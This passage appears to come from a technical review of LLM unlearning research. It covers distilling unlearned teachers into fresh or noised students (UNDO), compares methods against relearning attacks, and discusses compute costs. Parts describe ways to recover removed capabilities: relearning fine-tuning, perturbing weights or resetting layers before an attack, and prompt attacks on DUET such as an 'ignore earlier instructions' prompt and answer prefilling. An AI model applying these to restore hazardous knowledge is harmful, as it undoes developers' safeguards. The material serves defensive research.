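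The GradDiff teacher, at about 35, was far worse than noise. Its outputs could in principle leak the capability. To give the correct token an exceptionally low probability, a model may have to encode which token is correct, and a student that copied the pattern would learn it in reverse. The teacher could also score this badly by giving all ordinary Korean tokens very low probability, which doesn't require encoding the correct one. The distillation loss gives some protection against a leak because it responds only to the gap between the two models' probabilities. Once the student's probability for a token has fallen to one in a million, lowering it to one in a quadrillion barely reduces the loss, so training puts little pressure on the student to reproduce the fine ranking among tokens that the teacher rules out.

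RMU was a worse teacher than MaxEnt in this task. Its gentlest setting raised the English loss from 4.94 to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27. Its harshest setting raised the Korean loss to 11.28 but also raised the English loss to 9.85. MaxEnt did better on both languages at once, with an English loss of 4.99.

To distill the unlearned model, Lee and colleagues started a student of the same size from random weights and trained it on the reference model's original training text. The text needs no labels because the teacher's probabilities are the target for every token. The student received as many updates as the reference model had in pretraining, so the longer-education objection to the oracle experiment has much less force here. However, this requires roughly as much training as a second pretraining run.

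In all six combinations of method and task, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the suppressed model it had copied. This held both at the attacker's best learning rate and on average across learning rates. In some combinations, the student's relearning curve was close to that of Lee and colleagues' gold standard, a model trained only on filtered data.

The students were also trained on as much Korean text as the reference model, and it made up half of their training data. But the loss compared their predictions only with the teacher's, never with the real next token, and the teacher's predictions contained almost no information about that token. This is much like training a model on filtered data, with the teacher as the filter.

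### What a weak teacher passes on

The result was less impressive for RMU in arithmetic. The student still relearned more slowly than the RMU model itself, but it fell well short of the filtered model. Lee and colleagues trace this to the teacher:

| Arithmetic teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
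| RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

The scores in these trials are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that the test had 400 problems. If so, the MaxEnt teacher got five multiplication and division problems right, and the RMU teacher got 27 right.

A student can learn more from a teacher's probabilities than the teacher's twenty-seven correct answers suggest, because accuracy counts only the answer the model gives. For example, a teacher asked for 7 × 8 might give 54 a probability of 0.30 and 56 a probability of 0.25, with the rest scattered over other numbers. It would score zero on this problem, but a student that copies the probabilities would learn that 56 is one of the two most likely answers, and a few steps of relearning would make it the most likely. A student couldn't learn this from a teacher with nearly uniform outputs. Since the two tables of products and quotients are small and the training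 text repeats them constantly, the student would see even a faint preference for the right answer many times.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. RMU and MaxEnt differ in method as well as in how well they worked here. RMU scrambles activations inside the network without directly controlling the outputs, and it also damaged addition much more. Any of these differences could have affected the student. A cleaner test would distill several teachers made with the same method at different strengths. Lee and colleagues' trials with RMU supply a suitable series. As they raised the learning rate, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 22.8% to 13.8%, 6.8%, 3.5% and 2.5%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 75.8% to 44.3%. If relearning depends on hints in the outputs, students of the teachers made at higher learning rates should relearn more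 slowly, even though those teachers are worse at all four operations.

In the same series, stronger suppression leaves less for the student to find, but the student also copies the damage to the teacher's other skills. MaxEnt's better teacher had already lost about 8 percentage points on addition and subtraction before distillation. Accuracy also makes it hard for developers to judge when to stop, because a teacher can score near zero and still pass on enough of the unwanted ability to matter. In a preliminary trial by the same team, a student relearned how to write stories involving trees although its teacher had unlearned the ability.

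### Absence or trained noise

Lee and colleagues distilled every student on both forget and retain data. A student of the MaxEnt teacher spent about half of its language training learning to answer Korean text with noise. It may relearn Korean slowly partly because of that training, and not only because it never learned Korean. An oracle has had no such training, so even a student that relearns just as slowly as an oracle might do so for a different reason.

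Trained noise could slow an attacker in two ways. In the shallow case, the student has learned a rule like "if the text is Korean, spread the probability evenly", which relearning must first undo. This should be quick, because a model can bring its loss well below 12.4 just by learning which tokens are common in Korean, before it learns which token follows which. The student would lag behind the oracle for the first steps and then catch up.

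The deeper version follows from the dot products in Dolgova and colleagues' proof. A student that must give the same answer to all Korean text does not need to represent Korean phrases differently. If it learns to represent them all alike, φ(x) is nearly the same list of numbers for every phrase. A training step that makes the right next token more likely after one phrase then makes that token more likely after all the others, where it is usually wrong. The student would have to learn to distinguish Korean phrases again before it could learn much from them. An oracle with untrained Korean representations might learn Korean faster, because random representations differ from one another. Nobody has shown that this happens in these students, but it would slow relearning across the whole 500 steps.

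The oracle experiment counts against trained noise as the main explanation. The fresh student copied an oracle whose guesses about Korean were poor but had never been trained towards uniformity, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Fresh weights were therefore enough for resistance to relearning, even without a noisy teacher. The old-weights student spent just as long imitating ignorance of Korean but relearned it fast, so long training on bad answers was not enough to make the old weights resistant.

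The oracle experiment cannot show whether a noisier target has an additional effect, because the ignorance imitated there was mild compared with near-uniform outputs. In the second experiment, two effects could offset each other. Some Korean might leak through the teacher and speed the student up while the noise slows it down, leaving the curve near the oracle's.

To separate the effects, one would vary the teacher and the noise independently:

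| Source of the fresh model's English | Never trained on Korean text | Trained to give noise on Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| Real English text | The oracle | Noise-trained oracle |
| A suppressed teacher's outputs | English-only student | Unlearn-and-Distill student |

Lee and colleagues trained the oracle and the Unlearn-and-Distill student, but not a noise-trained oracle, the control that would decide the question. This control would start from random weights and train for as many steps as the student, learning English from real text and learning to output uniform probabilities on Korean. It would therefore have no latent Korean ability. If it then learned Korean as fast as the plain oracle, noise training would add no resistance, and the student's resistance could be attributed to a lack of Korean ability. If it learned much more slowly, the plain oracle would be too easy a standard,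 and the student should be compared with the noise-trained oracle instead. A student that relearned Korean faster than the noise-trained oracle would have acquired something from its teacher that helped it do so.

The English-only student would provide a second check. It would copy the suppressed teacher only on English text, so it would have no noise to undo when relearning Korean. If it still relearned slowly, that would be good evidence that the teacher's English outputs carried no useful information about Korean. The check works less well for arithmetic, because the problems to keep and the problems to forget look alike, and a teacher's answers to one kind may reveal something about the other.

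Teaching all four models an unrelated language as well would show whether any of them is simply slow to learn anything new.

The answer matters for security even if the curves look the same. If a model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it. But trained noise is a property of the weights, so an attacker who knows about it can try to remove it before relearning starts, for instance by resetting the layers that read and write Korean tokens to random values. This should help a great deal against a student protected by noise and very little against one that never learned Korean.

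## Partly randomised students and the cost in compute

A fresh student inherits no weights, so it resists relearning but also has to learn everything else from scratch, including the English or addition that the developer wanted to keep. Lee and colleagues designed UNDO to avoid part of that training. Its student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model, and the developer chooses how much to damage it.

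### Shrink, add noise, repair

UNDO has three steps. The developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, which in the main experiments was MaxEnt. The suppressed model becomes the teacher. The developer then copies it and perturbs every weight in the copy:

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · noise

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weight disappears. The noise scale β sets how large the added noise is. Take an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.02, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1:

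0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.2 + 0.0012 = 0.2012

The noise comes from Xavier initialisation, a standard method for setting starting weights that uses a narrower range for larger layers. In the feed-forward layers of the small language model, that range is about ±0.06. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the noise rarely moves a weight by more than 0.004, so UNDO mostly shrinks the old weights. With α = β = 1, UNDO replaces the old weights entirely and the student is a fresh model.

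In the third step, the damaged copy (the student) learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, with forward KL divergence as the loss. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one pass through the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

Adding one weight to the toy model from the first section shows how partial damage can give partial protection. Let the unwanted answer be a·b·x and the wanted answer c·b·x, so that both use b. The wanted answer is 2x, and suppression has left a = 0, b = 2 and c = 1. An attacker retraining the unwanted answer starts at a speed proportional to b², which is 4 here. Suppose all the weights are shrunk by 60%, to b = 0.8 and c = 0.4, and the model is then trained until c·b is 2 again. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves b² − a² − c², so b² ends at about 2.25. If the weights are shrunk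 by only 20%, b² ends at about 3.2. For a fresh student that starts near zero, b² still ends at 2, because the wanted answer needs b.

### Which setting matters

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning and took longer to repair. In the language task, resistance rose roughly linearly with training, and α = 0.2 already slowed the return of Korean noticeably. In arithmetic, resistance rose more steeply at first as training increased, but a meaningful improvement required α of at least 0.55.

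The more damaged students also trained for longer, and part of that training taught them to answer forget-set text with noise. The longer training might by itself slow relearning, though the oracle experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Distilling an undamaged copy for as many steps as the most damaged one would show whether it does.

A second sweep in the language task combined α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The choice of α largely determined both the resistance and the number of repair steps needed. Full-strength noise (β = 1) helped at α = 0.1, but at most other α values β made little difference, and less noise usually worked as well or better. Setting β to zero, which only shrinks the weights, can also work.

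Shrinking the weights is enough even though it leaves their proportions intact, possibly because later training has more effect on small weights. The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, moves a weight by an amount that depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on the weight's size. At a learning rate of 0.0009, a typical step changes a weight of 0.5 by about 0.2% and a weight of 0.2 by about 0.45%, so the repair can rearrange a shrunken network much faster.

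The team also tried spreading the noise over several rounds. In these informal trials, adding it all at once allowed faster distillation for the same resistance. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do the opposite and mix a little fresh noise into the weights at every training step:

new weights = γ · old weights + (1 − γ) · noise − η · (retain gradient) + c · η · (forget gradient)

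Here η is the step size, c is the weight given to forgetting, and γ is the share of the old weights kept at each step. If γ is 0.99, the original weights' direct contribution after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is close to what UNDO leaves at α = 0.6. The retain gradient repairs the damage as it occurs, and the method needs no teacher. Tran and Woo report strong resistance to relearning in image classifiers and image generators, but their results don't show which schedule is better for a language model.

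### Scoring robustness against two reference points

To plot resistance against compute, Lee and colleagues needed a single number for resistance. Write P for a model's performance on the forget task after a relearning attack. Their score is

robustness = (P of UNDO − P of unlearning only) / (P of data filtering − P of unlearning only)

Suppose, with invented figures, that after an attack the unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 62%. The score is (62 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.6, so UNDO has closed 60% of the gap between suppressing the capability and never training on the data.

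A score of 1 does not mean the attack failed. One member of the team noted that even the oracle reached about 50% in arithmetic under their attack. The score also doesn't show the size of the gap. If a longer attack brought the same three models to 90%, 85% and 87%, the score would still be 0.6, even though UNDO would lower the attacker's accuracy by only 3 percentage points instead of 18. A developer deciding whether to release a model would learn more from the amount of data and training an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy.

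Tran and Woo score the whole relearning curve instead. At each of a fixed number of relearning steps, they measure how far the model's error is above the error it would have after complete retraining on the forget set, then add up these gaps. The total captures a delay that a single measurement could miss. However, the formula does not include a filtered model, and a model that learns slowly because it is badly damaged also gets a high score.

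### From training steps to arithmetic operations

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and they repeat the figure in the abstract of the published conference version. But they measure compute as the number of training steps UNDO takes divided by the number the filtered model took, and the two kinds of step do not use the same amount of compute.

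When a model with N weights processes one token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Calculating how to change the weights takes about another 4N, so ordinary training takes about 6N operations per token. In distillation, the teacher also has to process the token to supply the target probabilities. If the teacher is the same size, this adds another 2N, for a total of about 8N.

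The amount of text in each step matters as well, and here the two tasks differ.

| | Arithmetic | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per step in pretraining | 360 | 400 |
| Sequences per step in distillation | 360 | 240 |
| Operations in a distillation step, relative to a pretraining step | 133% | 80% |
| 60–80% of the steps, converted to operations | 80–107% | 48–64% |

In arithmetic, most of the saving disappears, and at the upper end UNDO uses slightly more compute than training the filtered model. With equal batches, UNDO saves operations only if it needs fewer than 75% of the steps that training the filtered model takes. In the language task, UNDO's smaller batches more than offset the teacher's computation, so the saving is larger than the difference in step count. These conversions are based on equal average sequence lengths in both kinds of training and leave out the extra computation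 that attention needs on long texts.

In the language experiments, UNDO used 48–64% as much compute as training the filtered model, or 24–32% as much as pretraining the reference model, which trained on twice as much text.

At the intermediate setting of α = 0.6, Lee and colleagues put the requirement at around 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. The arithmetic figure is the same whether measured in text or steps. The language figure seems to come from their plot of steps. If so, the student processed only about 21% as much text as the filtered model.

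The stopping rule also accounts for part of the saving in compute. In arithmetic, 95% of the teacher's 79.5% accuracy is about 75.5%, whereas the reference model scored 87.5% before unlearning. In the language task, a loss 5% above the teacher's is about 5.24, equivalent to choosing among 189 equally likely tokens, compared with 147 for the teacher. UNDO may stop at these thresholds, but the compute reported for the filtered model covers its complete training run. Retraining would also take less compute if the developer stopped it at the same thresholds, but Lee and colleagues do not report when it reached them.

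Finally, a developer has to find a suitable α. In the essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, the lead author treats enough damage as necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, and expects the amount needed to depend on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability being removed. A developer who guesses too low will find out only after distilling and attacking the student, and then has to repeat the distillation. Saving the teacher's outputs for reuse would help, but storing the full probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take about 512 terabytes, assuming 256,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability.

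### Half the robustness for 30% of the training

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the paper on the held-out facts test, called the UNDO results underwhelming. He had hoped for a method that used 1% of pretraining compute and left almost nothing to recover. By his reading, getting even half the robustness of filtering takes about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, which he considered far too much. Roger assumed that the compute axis measures compute. If the 30% refers to steps instead, it corresponds to about 40% of the operations in arithmetic and 24% in language.

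One of the paper's authors replied that the percentages are useful for comparing noise levels but are not fixed compute requirements, since AI companies probably have faster ways to distill. Another agreed that the method takes a lot of compute but pointed out that developers previously had no option between suppression, which takes little, and retraining, which takes a lot.

Roger argued that a developer willing to spend half the compute of a retraining run on UNDO would do better to use ordinary distillation from an unlearned model. Distillation would not take much more compute, would protect better and would avoid an unusual operation on a valuable model. This is a strong argument against UNDO as the last step before release. Roger did come to accept spending perhaps 10% of the compute on UNDO as a trial before committing to a full distillation, because it would reveal a bad choice of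 forget set early. The trial would be informative only if the lightly damaged student had similar weaknesses to the eventual fresh one, and no experiment has tested whether it does.

He also thought UNDO probably makes models harder to jailbreak even at 1% of pretraining compute. That would be a smaller benefit than resistance to retraining, and the team did not test it.

### Why distillation should have been cheaper

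Distilling a completely fresh student took about as much compute as pretraining the filtered model. One participant in the same discussion had expected about 10% of that, and one of the paper's authors was also surprised.

We would expect distillation to be fast because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. Real text gives only one word at each occurrence, so a model trained on it needs about 100 occurrences to estimate the proportion to within 5 percentage points. A teacher that has already learned the proportion gives it to the student the first time the phrase comes up.

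The author offered two hypotheses. The first concerns temperature. Many distillation recipes divide both models' scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the less likely tokens have more influence on what the student learns. Lee and colleagues left the temperature at 1, and a higher one might have sped up distillation. It could also make unlearning less effective, because if the teacher still ranks the right Korean word above other unlikely words, flattening would make that trace easier for the student to learn.

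The second hypothesis is that pretraining was unusually short, so distillation seems to take a lot of compute by comparison. This is plausible, since the language reference model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, whereas Gemma-2-2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,000 per weight. If the compute needed to repair a network depends mainly on the network itself, it is a smaller share of the compute used in a long pretraining run.

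The estimate for a larger model depends heavily on whether the tokens needed for repair scale with the number of weights or with the size of the pretraining corpus. At α = 0.6, the language student needed roughly 2 tokens per weight. At the same rate, Gemma-2-2B would need about 4 billion tokens, or 0.2% of its pretraining corpus. If repair still took 35% of the corpus, it would need 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues' runs on Gemma-2-2B used 300 million tokens and took about 7 hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, the first estimate comes to about 100 GPU-hours and the second to more than 16,000.

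The attempt at α = 0.6 on that model failed, with MMLU accuracy still at the guessing level after distillation, but it used only 300 million tokens, which is too few under either assumption. The arithmetic student complicates the first estimate because it recovered with less than 0.1 tokens per weight, though on a much narrower task. These two small experiments therefore do not show whether UNDO on a commercial model would be a minor or a major expense for a developer.

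### When the developer distills anyway

Developers often distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. If they already plan to do this, Unlearn-and-Distill adds only the step of unlearning the teacher, which is quick. Lee and colleagues present this as the most practical use of their result, as does the lead author in his essay. The economic case for it is stronger than the one for UNDO.

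Distilling a small model from a much larger teacher, however, takes considerably more compute per token than training it directly. If the teacher has k times as many weights as the student, each token takes 1 + k/3 times as much compute as in ordinary training. With k = 5, that is about 2.7 times as much, and running the teacher accounts for more than half of the total. Distillation makes up for this if the student needs correspondingly less text or ends up better. A developer with no other reason to distill would have to weigh the extra compute against the work of labelling data for a filter.

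The student in the existing distillation run must also start from random weights, or at least from weights that never held the capability. Some developers build the student by cutting layers out of the large model, so it inherits old weights. The loss must come from the teacher's probabilities alone. If the student is also trained to predict the real next word, any hazardous text in the corpus will teach it the capability directly. Distillation usually comes before the training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the developer has to decide early what to remove. If a new hazard is discovered after release, removing it this way means distilling again.

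The saving applies only to the distilled model. If the developer also releases the large model, its weights still contain whatever the unlearning suppressed, and an attacker would target that model instead.

### Damage in the right place

UNDO perturbs every weight by the same rule, whether or not it matters for the unwanted capability. Roger suspected that noise aimed at the right weights could get close to full robustness with about 1% of pretraining compute, and the team agreed that the idea was promising. In the three-weight toy model, resetting only b to zero and keeping c = 1 leaves b² at about 1.56 after repair, lower than the value of 2 in a fresh student. Damaging the right weights can therefore, in principle, work better than a complete restart. But the toy model has one obvious weight to reset, and in a language model researchers would have to find the equivalent weights.

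A member of the team expected the difficulty to depend on how broad the capability is and how widely it is spread across the weights. Researchers have had some success tracing individual facts to particular parts of a network, but an ability such as deception probably draws on many skills the model also uses for harmless purposes. If removing the ability damaged those skills, repairing them would again take compute.

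*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives some evidence for being selective. It reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. What was unlearned without harming general performance survived the attack, but fine-tuning could usually reverse what was unlearned after the harm began. In these experiments, robustness could collapse once performance on the retain set worsened by as little as 0.1%.

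This may be consistent with UNDO, even though UNDO deliberately damages the model's general performance, because UNDO repairs the damage before release, using a teacher that does not show the capability. When an ordinary method leaves a model damaged, an attacker's fine-tuning can restore the hidden capability along with the general ones. If this explanation is right, a developer could damage the weights heavily or hardly at all, but should not release the model before repairing the damage.

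The small models used to test UNDO may also make untargeted damage look more effective than it would be elsewhere. The embedding table, which stores 320 numbers for each of 256,000 tokens, accounts for about 82 million of the language model's 100 million weights. Korean and English mostly use different rows of that table, so repairing the English rows does little to restore the Korean ones. Hazardous biology would not be separated in this way, because it is written in the same English words as other text. Perturbing only the table in one test, and everything except the table in another, would show how much of the resistance to relearning Korean comes from the table.

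## Direct comparisons between methods

UNDO needs far more training than an ordinary unlearning method, so it is worth using only if it protects much better. Lee and colleagues compared it with six other methods on the Korean and multiplication tasks, then tried it on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. The six were GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU; SAM and RepNoise, which aim to resist relearning; and UNDIAL, which uses distillation but keeps the old weights.

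### How SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL work

SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation. An ordinary unlearning method looks for weights that give a low unlearning loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood gives a low loss:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a small change to all the weights, ‖ε‖ is its length, and ρ is its maximum length. Finding the worst ε exactly would take too long, so each training step moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a model in a flat region should keep its unlearned behaviour for longer.

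Lee and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.001 to 0.1, which are small compared with how far an attack moves the weights. The small language model has about 18 million weights outside its embedding table. An early AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.0001 changes most of them by about 0.0001 each, which adds up to a distance of about 0.4 (0.0001 · √18,000,000). A single step can therefore move the weights four times as far as the largest ρ. The loss may stay flat at that distance, but SAM does not train for it.

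RepNoise (representation noising) pushes the model's activations on forget text towards random noise, whereas RMU pushes them in one fixed direction. This is meant to remove any information about the text that later layers, or an attacker's fine-tuning, could use.

UNDIAL starts from the original model's predictions on forget text. It lowers the score of the correct token by a fixed amount, turns the adjusted scores back into probabilities, and trains the model to match them. For example, if the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, lowering its score by 3 makes the target about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Unlike GradDiff, UNDIAL stops when it reaches this target. But a student that started from the old weights relearned quickly even after copying a real oracle, so a better target is unlikely to make UNDIAL robust.

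### Korean and multiplication after 40 and 500 steps

Lee and colleagues measured each model before relearning, after 40 steps and after 500. Forty steps amount to about 650,000 tokens of Korean in the language task, but only about 150 multiplication and division problems in the arithmetic task, because three-quarters of the attacker's text there was ordinary English. For UNDO, they used a MaxEnt teacher with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, and varied how fully the student had to recover before distillation stopped.

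GradDiff and MaxEnt balanced forgetting and retention well before the relearning attack, but deteriorated rapidly once it began. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated significantly under the stronger attacks. UNDO held up better than these methods at 40 and 500 steps, and came close to the model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the results for RMU and UNDIAL individually, but they conclude that UNDO sets a new Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method matched its resistance to relearning without giving up more retained performance.

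The poor results for SAM do not contradict the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, in which methods with built-in protection usually did better than those without it. That benchmark used 100 steps of relearning on forget text, and a method can slow an attacker down over 100 steps but still fail by step 500.

### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B learned about biology and computer security in ordinary pretraining, so unlearning this knowledge is closer to the task a developer would face. The forget and retain texts supplied with WMDP differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are. Lee and colleagues suspected that unlearning methods were using these other differences to reach a low loss, and then failing to generalise to the test questions. So they first had Google's Gemini Flash write questions and answers based on each set of texts, which made the forget and retain data more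 alike.

They unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU for 90 steps. To apply UNDO, they shrank the resulting model's weights by 25% without adding noise (α = 0.25, β = 0) and distilled on 300 million tokens. About 70% of this text came from educational web pages and Wikipedia, and most of the rest was instructions and answers generated by other language models.

Lee and colleagues write of seven relearning set-ups but list eight, which differed in three ways. The attacker trained on the original WMDP texts, on the questions and answers, or on a mixture that included Wikipedia. The sequences were 256 or 1,024 tokens long. In some set-ups, the attacker also damaged the weights slightly before relearning, using UNDO's formula with α = 0.05. RepNoise held up better against other set-ups but was much easier to attack after this damage, so testing without it would have overstated RepNoise's safety.

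UNDO slowed relearning after both MaxEnt and RMU, in biology and cybersecurity. Its models also scored 4.88 percentage points lower on MMLU on average. When Lee and colleagues plotted MMLU accuracy against resistance to relearning, UNDO was on the Pareto frontier for biology and competitive for cybersecurity. Other methods offered a similar trade-off, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had on the synthetic tasks.

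They could not simply use a higher α, because the model did not recover:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the model did no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues attribute this result to training for too short a time. In the language task at α = 0.6, repair took 35% of the pretraining corpus, which for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 billion tokens. They used an amount equal to 0.015% of the corpus. They also had no access to the original corpus, which may cover the model's abilities better than their substitute did. They expect AI companies, which have more compute and their own training data, to avoid both problems.

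Lee and colleagues did not test this hypothesis on Gemma-2-2B. Their table shows that heavier damage is harder to repair with a fixed amount of text, but not whether more text would repair it or whether the repaired model would then resist relearning. A first test could use far fewer than 700 billion tokens. For example, someone could distill the α = 0.35 model on 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens, and check whether MMLU accuracy rises from 37% and whether the model still relearns biology slowly. At the speed of the original runs, the 3-billion-token run would take about 70 hours on one H200.

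The low α alone may explain why UNDO lost its lead. In arithmetic, UNDO made no meaningful difference below α = 0.55, so an arithmetic comparison at α = 0.25 might also have ended in a tie. In that case, the WMDP experiment provides little evidence about UNDO at full strength. But a developer with the same resources would face the same limit. UNDO's distillation used more than 150 times as much text as the 90 steps of MaxEnt or RMU, yet UNDO did not clearly improve on SAM or RepNoise.

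### Tuning, budgets and who ran the tests

Lee and colleagues put reasonable effort into tuning the competing methods. On the synthetic tasks, they tried 12 learning rates each for GradDiff, MaxEnt, RMU and UNDIAL, eight values of ρ for SAM, and eight pairs of settings for RepNoise. But they chose the learning rates by how well each method balanced forgetting and retention, apparently before any attack, while they chose UNDO's settings after experiments that had measured relearning. With a different learning rate, a competing method might have forgotten slightly less at first but held up better under attack. However, they did not use the most robust version of UNDO, since a higher α would have protected better.

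Both SAM and RepNoise ran on top of MaxEnt, so the results may not carry over to other combinations, such as SAM with NPO in Fan and colleagues' benchmark. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues appear to have fixed ρ at 0.01 and both RepNoise settings at 1 without searching again. Since SAM and RepNoise already offered trade-offs similar to UNDO's, better tuning might have put them ahead. Lee and colleagues also considered TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, but in the time they had, they could not find settings that preserved enough of the model's general ability. The comparison also omits the newer weight-level methods.

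If anything, the choice of attacks on WMDP probably made UNDO look less robust compared with the other methods. Lee and colleagues ran every attack set-up on UNDO but only the most promising ones on all versions of the other methods, and for each method they reported the attack that recovered the most.

The difference in compute was also large on the synthetic tasks. Lee and colleagues' figure of 35% of the corpus at α = 0.6 is about 700 million tokens for the language student. MaxEnt needed at most 1.6 million, assuming it ran for the same 100 steps as in the earlier experiments. The comparison shows that UNDO protects better, but not that it protects better per unit of compute. Giving MaxEnt or GradDiff the same budget probably would not close the gap, because the old-weights student in the oracle experiment was trained for a very long time and still relearned fast. The effect of a longer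 run with SAM or RepNoise, which train for robustness directly, is harder to predict.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses a procedure that leaves the experimenter less freedom to choose settings. It trains models with two methods up to the same limit on damage to general text, attacks the model saved after every epoch, and compares models that had nearly equal forget accuracy before the attack. Applying this procedure to UNDO and SAM would show whether UNDO's lead depends on which version of each method the experimenter picks.

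The team that developed UNDO also tuned the competing methods and designed the attacks. This is normal in machine learning, and the team published its code, but researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method. Fan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the use of SAM for unlearning, mention distillation into a partly noised student as an existing defence but did not include it in their benchmark of twelve methods. All the UNDO results described here come from its developers, so an independent test would be more informative than another by the same team.

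### A teacher made with a prompt

Some developers train a student to match a teacher's behaviour without starting from a fresh or damaged model, which avoids most of the training. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) made their teacher by prompting the original model to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. They then trained the same model to match those outputs without the prompt.

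DUET trains the student only on the first token of each answer, teaching it to match the teacher's scores for the 1,000 tokens that the teacher rates highest. Zhong and colleagues argue that the first token largely determines how an answer continues. An answer that begins with "Unfortunately", for example, is unlikely to end with the right name. Training used 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 on other subjects. The Harry Potter questions total 1,319 tokens, while the books contain about 1.44 million.

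DUET reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's word overlap with the true answers to 500 Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Overlap on unrelated questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 61.5%. UNDIAL, which Zhong and colleagues ran for comparison, reduced the Harry Potter score only to 29.1. In Zephyr-7B, DUET cut accuracy on WMDP biology from 63.7% to 29.4%, while RMU cut it to 31.9% and reduced MMLU accuracy more.

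Part of the fall in word overlap may reflect a change in style. In one control, the teacher's only instruction was to shorten its answers. The student's score on the 500 questions still fell from 40.0 to 27.6, more than a third of DUET's drop. The score fell much less on the benchmark's original 100 questions, from 32.1 to 28.4.

Zhong and colleagues did not run a relearning test, but they did test a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions. This raised the prompted teacher's overlap from 4.5 to 37.6, almost back to the original level, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images as well as text. These results show that the student no longer depends on a removable instruction, but not whether its weights still contain the answers.

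A second set of prompts suggests that a model trained with DUET can still reveal the target information. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions as academic requests or requests for help with fan fiction, and another language model judged whether the answers revealed that information. They did in 35.6% of attempts on DUET, compared with 37.5% to 43.9% for three other unlearning methods. The researchers give no figure for the original model or for one never trained on the books, so some successes may be lucky guesses or errors by the judge. Anyone with the weights can also write the first few words of an answer and let the model continue, which bypasses the one position that DUET trained.

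Zhong and colleagues also replaced the prompted teacher with a model unlearned by gradient ascent. The student's overlap fell only to 19.5 on the 500 Harry Potter questions and halved to 42.9 on unrelated questions, while its MMLU accuracy dropped to 54.5%. When they used this teacher only for the Harry Potter questions, the student kept more of its general ability (77.8 on unrelated questions) but still scored 20.3 on Harry Potter. They conclude that a teacher with badly damaged general abilities is unsuitable for distillation.

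Lee and colleagues did distill successfully from a GradDiff teacher, but that teacher's English was barely damaged, and the student started from random weights and learned from every token position. DUET's student starts with its knowledge of Harry Potter intact and learns from only one position. If gradient ascent makes the teacher begin its answers with an odd token, the student can copy that token and then continue with what it knows. The failure may therefore be due as much to training on one position as to the quality of the teacher.

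### A teacher made from two small models

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, combined the original model with two much smaller ones. One small model, p, has learned the forget set, and the other, q, has learned only the retain set. The difference between their scores is an estimate of what the forget set contributed, and the method adds it to the scores of the large model, P:

teacher's scores = scores of P + w · (scores of q − scores of p)

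The number w sets the strength of the adjustment. After the softmax, the adjustment multiplies P's probability for each token by (q/p)ʷ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose P gives the true name 0.8 and a false one 0.2, p gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and q gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With w = 1.5, the products are about 0.15 and 0.57, so the teacher gives the true name a probability of 0.21 and the false one 0.79.

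In effect, q is a small oracle, and the teacher estimates what a large oracle, a model that never saw the forget set, would output. DUET's teacher is instead meant to produce refusals. Training q requires data that someone has already sorted, and the sorting is easy for a benchmark but much harder for a broad subject like hazardous biology.

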